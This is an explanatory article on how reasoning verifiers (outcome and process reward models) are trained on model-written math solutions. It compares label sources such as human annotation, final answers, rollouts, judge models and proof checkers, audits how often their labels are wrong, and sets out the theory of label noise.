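# Training reasoning verifiers on model-generated solutions: wrong labels, their effects and their correction

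## What a reasoning verifier is and where its training labels come from

A reasoning verifier is a language model that judges whether another model's step-by-step solution to a problem is right. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several candidate solutions and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from their scores. Most research on verifiers concerns mathematics, because a computer can easily compare a final number with a reference answer.

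A verifier learns from solutions labeled correct or incorrect, either as a whole or step by step. Models write most of these solutions, and the labels usually come from an automatic procedure that makes mistakes. What the verifier learns depends on that procedure as much as on the solutions.

### Why a model writes many solutions

A model might be asked how much money a club takes in if it buys 4 packs of 6 tickets, gives 8 tickets away and sells the rest for $2 each. The model might write that the club has 4 × 6 = 24 tickets, that 24 − 8 = 16 are left to sell, and that 16 × 2 = 32, so the answer is $32. The written steps and the answer together are a solution, which many papers call a chain of thought or a reasoning path.

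Language models solve many more math word problems when they write out the steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) compiled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained GPT-3 models on it. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. But these models could not correct a mistake once they had written it, and one early mistake could make the rest of the solution wrong.

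One way around this is to sample many solutions and choose among them. Because a model generates each word partly at random, a hundred attempts at one problem give many different solutions, and some may be right even when the most likely one is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per test problem, scored each with a verifier and returned the one with the highest score. This way, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain they estimated as roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size.

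Majority voting returns the most frequent answer and needs no verifier, but it fails when most of the samples share the same wrong answer. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022) combines majority voting with verifier scores by adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

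### Outcome, process and generative verifiers

The 2021 verifier was an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns from one label per solution, whereas a process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their ORM also produced a score after every step, but it was trained to predict at every step whether the final answer was right. Their PRM was trained to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

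The usual training objective for both is binary cross-entropy. For a solution with $n$ steps, let $y_i$ be the label of step $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and $r_i$ the verifier's score for it, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the verifier to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

An ORM that gives one score per solution has a single term in the sum. (Some papers omit the minus sign from the formula, in which case training has to maximise it.) Suppose the verifier scores a sound step at 0.9. If the label is 1, the step adds 0.105 to the loss. If the label is wrongly 0, it adds 2.303, about 22 times as much, and training pushes the score down. The loss is computed as if every label were correct, so a wrong label adds most to it when the verifier has confidently judged the step correctly. Cobbe and colleagues used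 squared error instead and found that cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

A PRM scores each step, so comparing solutions requires combining each solution's scores into a single number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is read as a probability. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the minimum. The two rules can rank solutions differently. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, so the product penalises longer solutions.

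The term "PRM" is confusing because it has two meanings. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some papers use it for models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call such a model a value model and keep "PRM" for one that judges the current step. Training a PRM on estimates of future success teaches it something other than correctness. For example, a correct first step on a very hard problem is unlikely to lead a weak model to the answer, while a partial solution that contains a slip is likely to succeed if the next line will probably repair it.

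Both kinds of verifier can be classifiers that output only a number. A generative verifier gives its verdict in words. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict, and the score is averaged over 32 such checks. In one example from the paper, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, but the solution gives a total of $8 because it takes $10 as the price of the pair. The classifier scored this solution 0.999 and the generative verifier scored it 0.0015.

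Generative verifiers need examples of written checks, and models write those too. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model check solutions step by step and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched human labels on every step. About 8,000 labels were enough for this filtering. The filter does not catch checks that reach the right verdicts for bad reasons.

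### Who wrote the solution, and who labelled it

Phrases like "synthetic data" and "human-annotated data" do not distinguish who wrote the solutions in a training set from who labelled them. For PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, Lightman and colleagues hired people to label the steps, but a single model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The only exception is a small early phase, about 5% of the labels, in which labellers could write their own step if all of the model's suggestions were bad.

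Researchers can also change the solutions or the labels separately. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a verifier on the solutions in PRM800K without using any of the human labels. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team labelled the same 860,000 model-written solutions by two different procedures. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classifies training data as human, automated or hybrid according to where the labels come from. Better labels fix the problem of wrong labels, but they don't help with the separate problem of solutions written in an unfamiliar style.

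### Human step labels

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators GSM8K problems, each with a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. This meant a step that states something incorrect or that must be undone to reach the right solution. They labelled all steps before the marked one as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. They removed about a fifth of the data because the annotator disagreed too often with others or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

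PRM800K is about eighty times larger and covers MATH, a set of competition problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They used neutral for acceptable steps that did not advance the solution, which let the team decide later how to treat doubtful cases. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method.

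In the early phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point, which proved slow and repetitive. In the main phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. A verifier learns little from a solution with an obvious blunder, so the team ranked solutions with its current best PRM and showed labellers the ones that scored highly but had a wrong final answer. The team did this in ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

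Before the main phase, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The team included more test questions in every round and dropped labellers whose work got worse. It collected 1,085,590 labels, and after it removed the test questions and unfinished items, about 800,000 remained, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

### Labels from the final answer

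Cobbe and colleagues introduced a way to label GSM8K solutions without anyone reading them. They trained a generator briefly on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct. This produced 750,000 labels and required only running the generator and comparing numbers. They noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and are still labelled correct.

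A final-answer label also doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. Li and colleagues developed an early method for getting step labels from the same data. Their procedure collects the intermediate results from all the solutions to a problem that reach the right answer. In each wrong-answer solution, it then finds the first step whose result appears in none of the right-answer solutions, and labels that step and all later ones negative. In their illustration, one right-answer solution has the results 7, 9, 18. A wrong-answer solution produces an 8 at its third step, and the negative labels start there because no right-answer solution contains an 8. For problems without numbers, they used a small language model to classify whether two steps mean the same thing.

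Both procedures need a reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that uses final answers in a third way, without step labels. It trains a model only on final-answer labels and takes step scores from that model.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang and colleagues made step labels from final answers in a different way, and theirs became the common method. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and have a model, the completer, finish the solution several times. If $k$ of the $K$ continuations reach the reference answer, the step can get either of two labels:

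$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{k}{K}\qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=0\end{cases}$$

A step's soft label is the share of its continuations that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with $K = 8$ and labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained on hard labels, mainly because those fit the usual way of training language models. The Qwen team also used eight continuations, tried both kinds of label, and deleted the steps after the first one labelled 0.

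A rollout label depends on the completer as well as the step. A strong completer may recover from a mistaken step, and a weak one may fail from a correct step. The hard label is especially likely to mark mistaken steps as correct. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, so the mistaken step is labeled "correct" more often than not. Raising $K$, the number of continuations, makes the soft label more precise but makes the hard label more likely to accept a mistaken step.

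Labelling steps by continuation is appealing because it needs no human annotators, but it takes a lot of computing. With eight continuations for each of ten steps, labelling one solution takes 80 generations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if each one brings the solution to ten steps in total, the completer writes 360 steps, or as much text as 36 whole solutions. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less computing. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) proposes scoring a step by how far it shifts a model's probability towards the right answer and away from a wrong one. This method needs no continuations, and it cut the time and computing for labels by more than 80%.

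### Labels from a judge model

A developer can also ask a capable language model which steps of a solution are wrong. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team did this for their 860,000 solutions, using a 72-billion-parameter general model. The model can judge a whole solution in one pass, whereas rollouts take dozens of generations. It can also work without a reference answer, and *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to label steps when none is available.

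Gadetsky and colleagues estimate where a solution first goes wrong from the probabilities their judge model assigns to step labels, rather than by asking it for a verdict. They insert a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next step, then measure the probability the model assigns to those signs. The placement with the highest total log-probability gives the model's best guess at the first mistake. They then train a verifier to favour such placements, scoring several solutions together so that each provides context for the next.

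Labels from a judge model repeat the judge's mistakes. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, object that a verifier trained on such labels merely copies the abilities of a stronger model. A judge's performance also depends on how its instructions are worded. When Khalifa and colleagues changed a few words, their judge's score on a standard test moved by up to 3 or 4 points.

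### Labels from proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that decides mechanically whether a formal statement follows from others. Kamoi and colleagues used two, Z3 and Isabelle, to label steps. Suppose a model must derive C from the premises "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. Its first step derives B from A and "A implies B". The checker adds "not B" to those two premises and finds no way to make all three true, so the step is correct. The second step derives C from B and "A implies B". Both of the cited statements can be true while C is false, so the step is incorrect because the model cited the wrong premise, although C does follow from the full list. They made 40,000 step labels this way, half for logic problems and half for formal proofs about word problems.

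Those solutions are in formal notation, but most solutions that a verifier has to judge are in ordinary prose. To label prose solutions, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has a model prove a theorem in one pass, writing each step both as a sentence and in the language of Lean, another proof checker. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it would then repair or abandon the mistakes that the method is meant to label. Lean then checks the formal steps. If one fails, a second model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean syntax, and may try once to fix the syntax. Sentences before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones get "incorrect".

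The resulting dataset contains 10,634 proofs, written by Claude models, with 152,005 step labels. Labeling required neither human annotation nor a final answer. Lean doesn't check the prose, so the labels' accuracy depends on how well each sentence matches its formal version, and a model has to judge that match.

### One solution under every procedure

Suppose that a model solving the earlier problem about the club and its tickets makes a subtraction error in the second step. It writes 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 8 = 14, then 14 × 2 = 28, and answers $28 instead of $32. Suppose also that the judge spots the error, and that a completer reaches the right answer seven times out of eight when it continues from the first step, but only once out of eight from the second, when it happens to redo the subtraction.

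| Label source | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 8 = 14 | 14 × 2 = 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first major mistake | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Human, PRM800K main phase | positive | negative | no label |
| Final answer | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Matching of intermediate results | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Rollouts, soft label | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rollouts, hard label | correct | correct | incorrect |
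| Judge model, asked for the first mistake | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Proof checker, each step by itself | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Proof checker, from the first failure on | correct | incorrect | incorrect |

The final-answer label marks every step wrong, including the sound first step. The hard rollout label marks the mistaken step correct because one continuation happened to reach the right answer. The disagreement over the third step has a different cause. That step correctly doubles 14 to get 28, but 14 is the wrong number to double. Whether the step counts as correct is a matter of convention, so many datasets and tests ignore everything after the first mistake.

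The second step could instead read "the club gives away 8 tickets, so it sells 8 × 2 = 16", followed by a third step of 16 × 2 = 32. The reasoning in the second step makes no sense, but 16 is still the right number. The final answer is also right, so the final-answer label is "correct". Every intermediate result also occurs in sound solutions. A completer that continues from 16 will nearly always reach 32, so both rollout labels will be high. Even a proof checker could pass the step if the formal version asserts only that 8 × 2 = 16. Only a human or model that follows the reasoning has a good chance of catching the error.

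### Two ways to test a verifier

The older test is best-of-N accuracy. A generator writes N solutions to each test problem, the verifier picks one, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. Lightman and colleagues reported 78.2% for their best PRM on 500 held-out MATH problems. The score depends heavily on the generator. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team drew eight solutions per problem from one of their own models on seven benchmarks. On average, majority voting got 66.2% of the problems right, and at least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7%, so a perfect verifier could have beaten voting by only 8.5 points. Best-of-N also grades by the final answer, so the nonsense solution above would count as correct.

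*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a verifier's judgement directly. The verifier must name the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. The team assembled 3,400 solutions by twelve generators to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics supplied the reference labels. Three labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

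The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions, where only identifying the exact first wrong step counts as correct, and accuracy $b$ on flawless ones.

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a verifier can't score well by approving everything. On the hardest subset, one verifier that the Qwen team trained on Wang and colleagues' labels got 95.0% of the flawless solutions right and 4.0% of the flawed ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of those numbers, is 7.7, while their ordinary average is 49.5.

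Computing this metric requires turning a PRM's scores into a verdict, usually by naming the first step whose score falls below a threshold. For PRMs that output a plain score, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K subset and kept it for the other three. The best PRM in their evaluation, which they had trained on PRM800K, averaged 56.5 across the four subsets. By October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had prompted four commercial models with no special training as verifiers, and the models' averages ranged from 79.8 to 84.9.

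## How often the labels are wrong: audits by people and stronger models

ProcessBench compares a verifier's verdicts with those of careful readers, and researchers can check training labels in the same way. A label is a false positive if it marks flawed reasoning as correct and a false negative if it marks sound reasoning as incorrect. Most audits of final-answer labels look for false positives by having someone read solutions with the right answer and count those with a bad step. The samples are small because these audits require the careful reading that automatic labels avoid.

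### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues had two annotators read right-answer solutions to 200 GSM8K problems from each of ten models. One was a 70-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on the dataset's worked solutions. On average, an annotator found a wrong step in 11.4% of its right-answer solutions. Both annotators faulted 4.8% of these solutions, and at least one faulted 18.0%.

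The team chose these solutions by majority vote, sampling 96 per problem and taking a random one with the most common answer. A verifier's training set also contains solutions that reach the right answer when most other samples don't, and those probably have more flaws.

In one example, which the team picked for being especially bad, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but it also writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". This solution came from a different model, which the team had trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Annotators found faults in 19.8% of that model's solutions that reached the right answer.

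In another of its solutions, two mistakes cancel. A man wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. That makes 65, so he is 55 short. The model added up the sales as 55 and subtracted them from 120 to get 65. It then treated 65 as the number sold, subtracted that from 120, and got 55.

Li and colleagues also audited GSM8K solutions, using 200 test questions and three solutions to each by OpenAI's code-davinci-002. For 100 of the questions, all three answers were right, and the annotators, master's students, found every step in those solutions correct. They found redundant steps in 40% of the randomly chosen solutions.

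The choice of questions explains part of the difference. The audit used questions on which all three solutions succeeded, and these are likely to be easy for the model. Verifiers had picked two of the three solutions and the third was random, so the audit covers 100 random solutions to fairly easy questions. If 3% of such solutions were flawed, a sample of 100 would contain no flawed ones about one time in twenty.

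Harder problems produce more false positives. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a Google model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The researchers read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. They counted a solution as a false positive if its answer was right but its reasoning was incorrect or incomplete.

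| MATH difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with flawed reasoning | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average weights each level by how often the model gets the answer right, so the hardest problems have little effect on it. A developer who trains a verifier mainly on hard problems should expect a rate closer to 30%. But the 30% figure comes from at most 20 solutions, and 6 flawed solutions out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

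Lewkowycz and colleagues also sampled 256 solutions per problem and, where only one reached the right answer, read that solution. They estimated that 30% of these solutions were false positives. This matters for training sets because final-answer labels mark every solution with the right answer as positive, however rarely the model reaches that answer.

More capable models also reach right answers through flawed steps. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which answers 87.1% of MATH problems correctly by majority vote, against 43.4% for the Minerva model. They checked a random selection of the right-answer solutions by hand. A substantial share had flawed steps, and the share grew with difficulty from GSM8K up to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They also counted right-answer solutions with flawed steps in ProcessBench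 and found 7 from GSM8K, 94 from MATH, 161 from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH. Together these make up 15% of the benchmark, but the four counts can't be compared as rates because the subsets differ in size.

### Why the rates differ so much

Flawed solutions make up a larger share of right answers on harder problems, largely because sound solutions are rarer there. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed steps in 2% of its attempts at any problem. On an easy problem that it solves soundly 80% of the time, flawed solutions make up 2 of every 82 right answers, or 2.4%. On a hard problem that it solves soundly 5% of the time, they make up 2 of every 7, or 29%. For the same reason, a single right answer among 256 attempts is suspect.

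The number of possible answers matters even more. Suppose a share $s$ of a model's solutions is sound and always gives the right answer, and the rest guess evenly among $m$ options. The share of right answers that are false positives is then

$$\frac{(1-s)/m}{s+(1-s)/m}$$

If 60 of every 100 solutions to a yes-or-no question are sound and the other 40 are random guesses, about 20 of the guesses will be right. Then 20 of the 80 positive labels, or 25%, are false. With five options, only about 8 guesses are right, so 8 of the 68 positive labels, or about 12%, are false. If the answer could equally well be any of a thousand numbers, guessing makes less than 0.1% of the positive labels false. Most false positives in open-ended mathematics must therefore have other causes, such as garbled wording, mistakes that cancel or steps that the model never justifies.

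Yes-or-no questions produced the worst result of any audit here. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. For example, one asks whether a llama could have given birth twice during the 1945–46 war in Vietnam, which lasted six months according to the dataset. The answer is no, because a llama pregnancy takes eleven months, but a solution that put it at three years would also reach the correct answer. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of the solutions with correct answers.

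These numbers are close to what guessing would produce. Valid solutions with right answers make up 19% of 59%, or about 11%, of all solutions. If the answers in the other 89% were decided by coin flip, about 56% of all answers would be right, and 80% of the right answers would be false positives. The actual figures were 59% and 81%. This doesn't prove that the model was guessing, since a solution can contain a false fact that doesn't affect the answer.

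The 19% figure also depends on GPT-4's verdicts. Kawabata and Sugawara gave GPT-4 the supporting facts that come with each question and compared its verdicts with their own on 100 solutions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.62. A fair number of GPT-4's verdicts could therefore be wrong, but hardly enough to turn 19% into a large majority.

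Li and colleagues had suspected this problem earlier. They had a model write solutions for StrategyQA, which has two answer options, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with more, and kept those with the right answer as examples for later prompts. They compared their results with those of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, under majority voting. Their method came within 0.8 points of PaLM on CommonsenseQA but fell 3.0 points short on StrategyQA. They suggested that more of the StrategyQA examples had reached the right answer by bad reasoning because there were only two options. The formula predicts an effect in this direction, but a difference in final scores could have other causes.

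The readers also applied different standards. Uesato and colleagues asked readers to mark only major mistakes, while Lewkowycz and colleagues also counted gaps in the reasoning. GPT-4 checked both facts and logic.

| Audit | Problems | Generator | Reader | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GSM8K, questions with three right answers out of three | code-davinci-002 | students | none found |
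| Lewkowycz and colleagues | MATH | Minerva 62B | research team | 8% |
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | fine-tuned 70B model | two annotators | 11.4% |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | StrategyQA | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4 | 81% |

The error rate of final-answer labels varies too much with the model and the task for a single figure to be of much use. It may be a few percent for a capable model on grade-school arithmetic, and it can reach 30% on competition problems. When a weak model answers yes-or-no questions, most positive labels can be false.

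Final-answer labels can also be false negatives, when a program marks a correct answer wrong. This is a small risk on GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number. In MATH, the reference answer might be $1/\sqrt{3}$ and the model's answer $\sqrt{3}/3$. These are equal, but a program that only compared the text would label a sound solution incorrect. Lewkowycz and colleagues used a computer algebra program to compare answers and catch such cases.

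### Rollout labels

The errors in rollout labels depend on the completer's strengths and weaknesses. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to make hard labels for the solutions in ProcessBench, with eight continuations per step. It then compared the first step that the rollouts marked wrong with the first step that human annotators had marked wrong.

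Suppose the first real mistake in a ten-step solution is at step 6. A weak completer may be unable to finish the problem even from step 3, which is sound, so the rollouts place the first mistake too early, at step 3. A strong completer may repair the mistake when continuing from step 6 or step 7, so the rollouts place the first mistake at step 8, when the errors have piled up. If it can repair everything, every step of the flawed solution is labelled correct.

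To see when each kind of error occurs, Ding and colleagues had each completer attempt every problem from scratch 16 times and measured its success rate, which they call "self-confidence". Labels that came too early were concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solved. The distribution of labels that came too late depended more on the model. With the stronger Qwen completer, they were concentrated on problems that it usually solved, where it was good at repairing mistakes. With a Llama completer, they were spread more evenly.

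Overall, labels were most accurate on problems that the completer usually solved. If it solved a problem at least 75% of the time and the rollouts revealed no mistake in a solution, a hidden mistake was much less likely than on harder problems. When the rollouts revealed a mistake on such problems, the labelled step was usually near the right one but often a little late.

These errors are systematic, so sampling more continuations does not average them out. A completer that can't solve a problem will keep failing even from correct steps, and one that readily fixes a certain mistake will keep fixing it.

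*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels from seven completers with the human step labels in a test portion of PRM800K. The two matched on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Agreement was 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1% for general-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It was slightly higher, at 64.6% to 66.5%, for Qwen models specialised in mathematics, but those with 7 billion parameters did no better than those with 1.5 billion. Sampling more continuations did not close the gap with the human labels either.

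Agreement of about 65% is low, because 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct. If the test portion has a similar mix, marking every step correct without reading it would match the human labels more often than any of the seven completers did. Labels made that way would be useless for training. Rollout labels are very noisy, but they do carry information about where solutions fail.

A larger completer may not make labels more accurate, because it reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The table below shows both error rates for two invented completers, with eight continuations from each step. The false negative rate is the chance that all eight fail from a sound step, and the false positive rate is the chance that at least one succeeds from a mistaken step.

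| | Weak completer | Strong completer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one continuation succeeds from a sound step | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that one continuation succeeds from a mistaken step | 1% | 10% |
| Sound steps labelled incorrect | 43% | 0.1% |
| Mistaken steps labelled correct | 8% | 57% |

If half the steps are wrong, the weak completer mislabels 25% of all steps and the strong one 29%. The totals are similar, but a verifier trained on the weak completer's labels would learn to reject sound steps on hard problems, while one trained on the strong completer's labels would learn to accept mistakes that are easy to repair.

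Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared rollout labels with judge labels rather than human labels. The two procedures agreed on the location of the first mistake in about 40% of their 860,000 solutions. When two labels disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the two error rates add up to at least about 60%. The comparison doesn't show how much of that error comes from each procedure.

### Judge labels

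The judge in that comparison was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues also report its performance on ProcessBench, which gives an idea of how far to trust it, though this is not quite an audit of their training labels because the solutions are different.

| ProcessBench subset | Flawed solutions in which the judge found the first mistake | Sound solutions that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
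| GSM8K | 62.8% | 96.9% |
| MATH | 46.3% | 93.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6% | 90.9% |

The judge rarely marks a sound solution as flawed, even on the hardest problems. But on Omni-MATH, it misses the first mistake or puts it in the wrong place in nearly two thirds of flawed solutions. Its labels will therefore tend to be too lenient, especially on hard problems.

Unlike a completer, a judge gets better as the model behind it improves. On the benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has an average F1 of 61.2, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, reached 87.9 and found the first mistake in 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A stronger completer can repair more mistakes and still reach the right answer, which leads to wrong steps being labelled correct, but a judge's label doesn't depend on whether the model could have repaired the mistake.

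Outside mathematics, there is less to check a judge's labels against. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) trained a verifier for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times and reasoning about the results. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, was given the reference answer and labelled 109,664 steps as good or bad. The researchers then labelled the steps of 50 solutions by the same rules and agreed with QwQ-32B 84% of the time.

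The team also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 samples. It agreed with QwQ-32B on 81% of them, with a kappa of 0.61, but agreement varied greatly by step type.

| Type of step | Steps checked | Agreement between the two models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

With two possible labels, 56% agreement is barely better than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of judging whether a step adds useful information. Under their rules, a step is bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution, so a true but repetitive thought counts as bad. Such steps make up only 0.5% of their training data, and the low agreement does little harm there. It matters more in mathematics, where nearly every step is reasoning, although a judge there usually decides only whether a step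 is correct. The 91% agreement on final answers does not measure accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake.

### Human labels

All of these error rates were measured against another label, in most cases one written by a person, and people make mistakes too. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators on four solutions. Three of the researchers had agreed on the first mistake in each solution, and the team hired the 21 candidates who got at least three right. Four of the 21 still agreed with other annotators less than 75% of the time. The team reviewed the disputed cases, found that these four had typically made the error, and threw out their work, which was 21% of the labels collected for training.

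The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step in 92% of cases, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly inflated because the team used the same solutions to decide which annotators to drop. Many of the training solutions had wrong answers, which usually come from a fairly clear mistake.

Agreement was much lower on the right-answer solutions that produced the 11.4% figure. There the annotators had to say whether the whole solution was correct, and they gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

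$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Both annotators passed most solutions, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time even if each had picked the few bad ones at random. They actually agreed 87% of the time, which is only about a third of the way from 80% to 100%. Of the fine-tuned model's solutions, 18.0% were faulted by at least one annotator and 4.8% by both, so both faulted only about a quarter of the solutions that either one did.

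Some of the annotators' objections were weak. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that annotators had faulted even though the final answers were right. The researchers would have accepted one of these, because the annotator had objected to a blank line before the answer. In another, the annotator rejected a step saying that 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6, where the only visible fault is a rounding error in the calculator's output. Five solutions are too few to correct the 11.4% figure, but they suggest it may be somewhat too high.

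ProcessBench avoids most of this noise because Zheng and colleagues kept only solutions on which three annotators agreed. The results that Ding and colleagues and the Qwen team obtained with it therefore apply only to such solutions. Automatic labels probably do worse on the rest, which may have no agreed label to compare them with.

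## What theory predicts wrong labels will do

The effect of wrong labels on a verifier depends as much on which solutions have them as on the number an audit finds. If the errors are random, the verifier can still learn to rank better solutions above worse ones, and more data makes up for the noise. But the verifier also learns any pattern in the errors, and more data doesn't correct this.

### Errors that fall at random

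Let $\eta$ be the probability that a solution is sound, given everything the verifier can tell from the text. Suppose the labelling procedure marks a sound solution wrong with probability $\rho_+$ and a flawed one right with probability $\rho_-$. A positive label comes either from a sound solution with a right label or from a flawed solution with a wrong one, so its total probability is

$$\tilde\eta=(1-\rho_+)\,\eta+\rho_-\,(1-\eta)=\rho_-+(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta$$

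With enough of these labels, the verifier's score approaches $\tilde\eta$ instead of $\eta$. As long as $\rho_++\rho_-<1$, $\tilde\eta$ rises with $\eta$, and the verifier ranks solutions in the same order as it would with perfect labels. If the two rates add up to exactly 1, every solution has the same chance of a positive label, so the verifier cannot learn to rank solutions from the labels, and if they add up to more than 1, it ranks them in reverse order.

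The scores themselves do change. With $\rho_+=5\%$ and $\rho_-=30\%$, a certainly sound solution scores 0.95 and a certainly flawed one 0.30. A developer who accepts everything above 0.5 would accept solutions with only a 31% chance of being sound. To accept those that are more likely sound than not, the developer needs the cut-off

$$\theta=\frac{1-\rho_++\rho_-}{2}$$

which is 0.625 here. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the convenient special case: if the two rates are equal and below one half, the cut-off stays at 0.5. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same model to data from astronomy, concludes that finding the cut-off is the only difficulty with labels of this kind.

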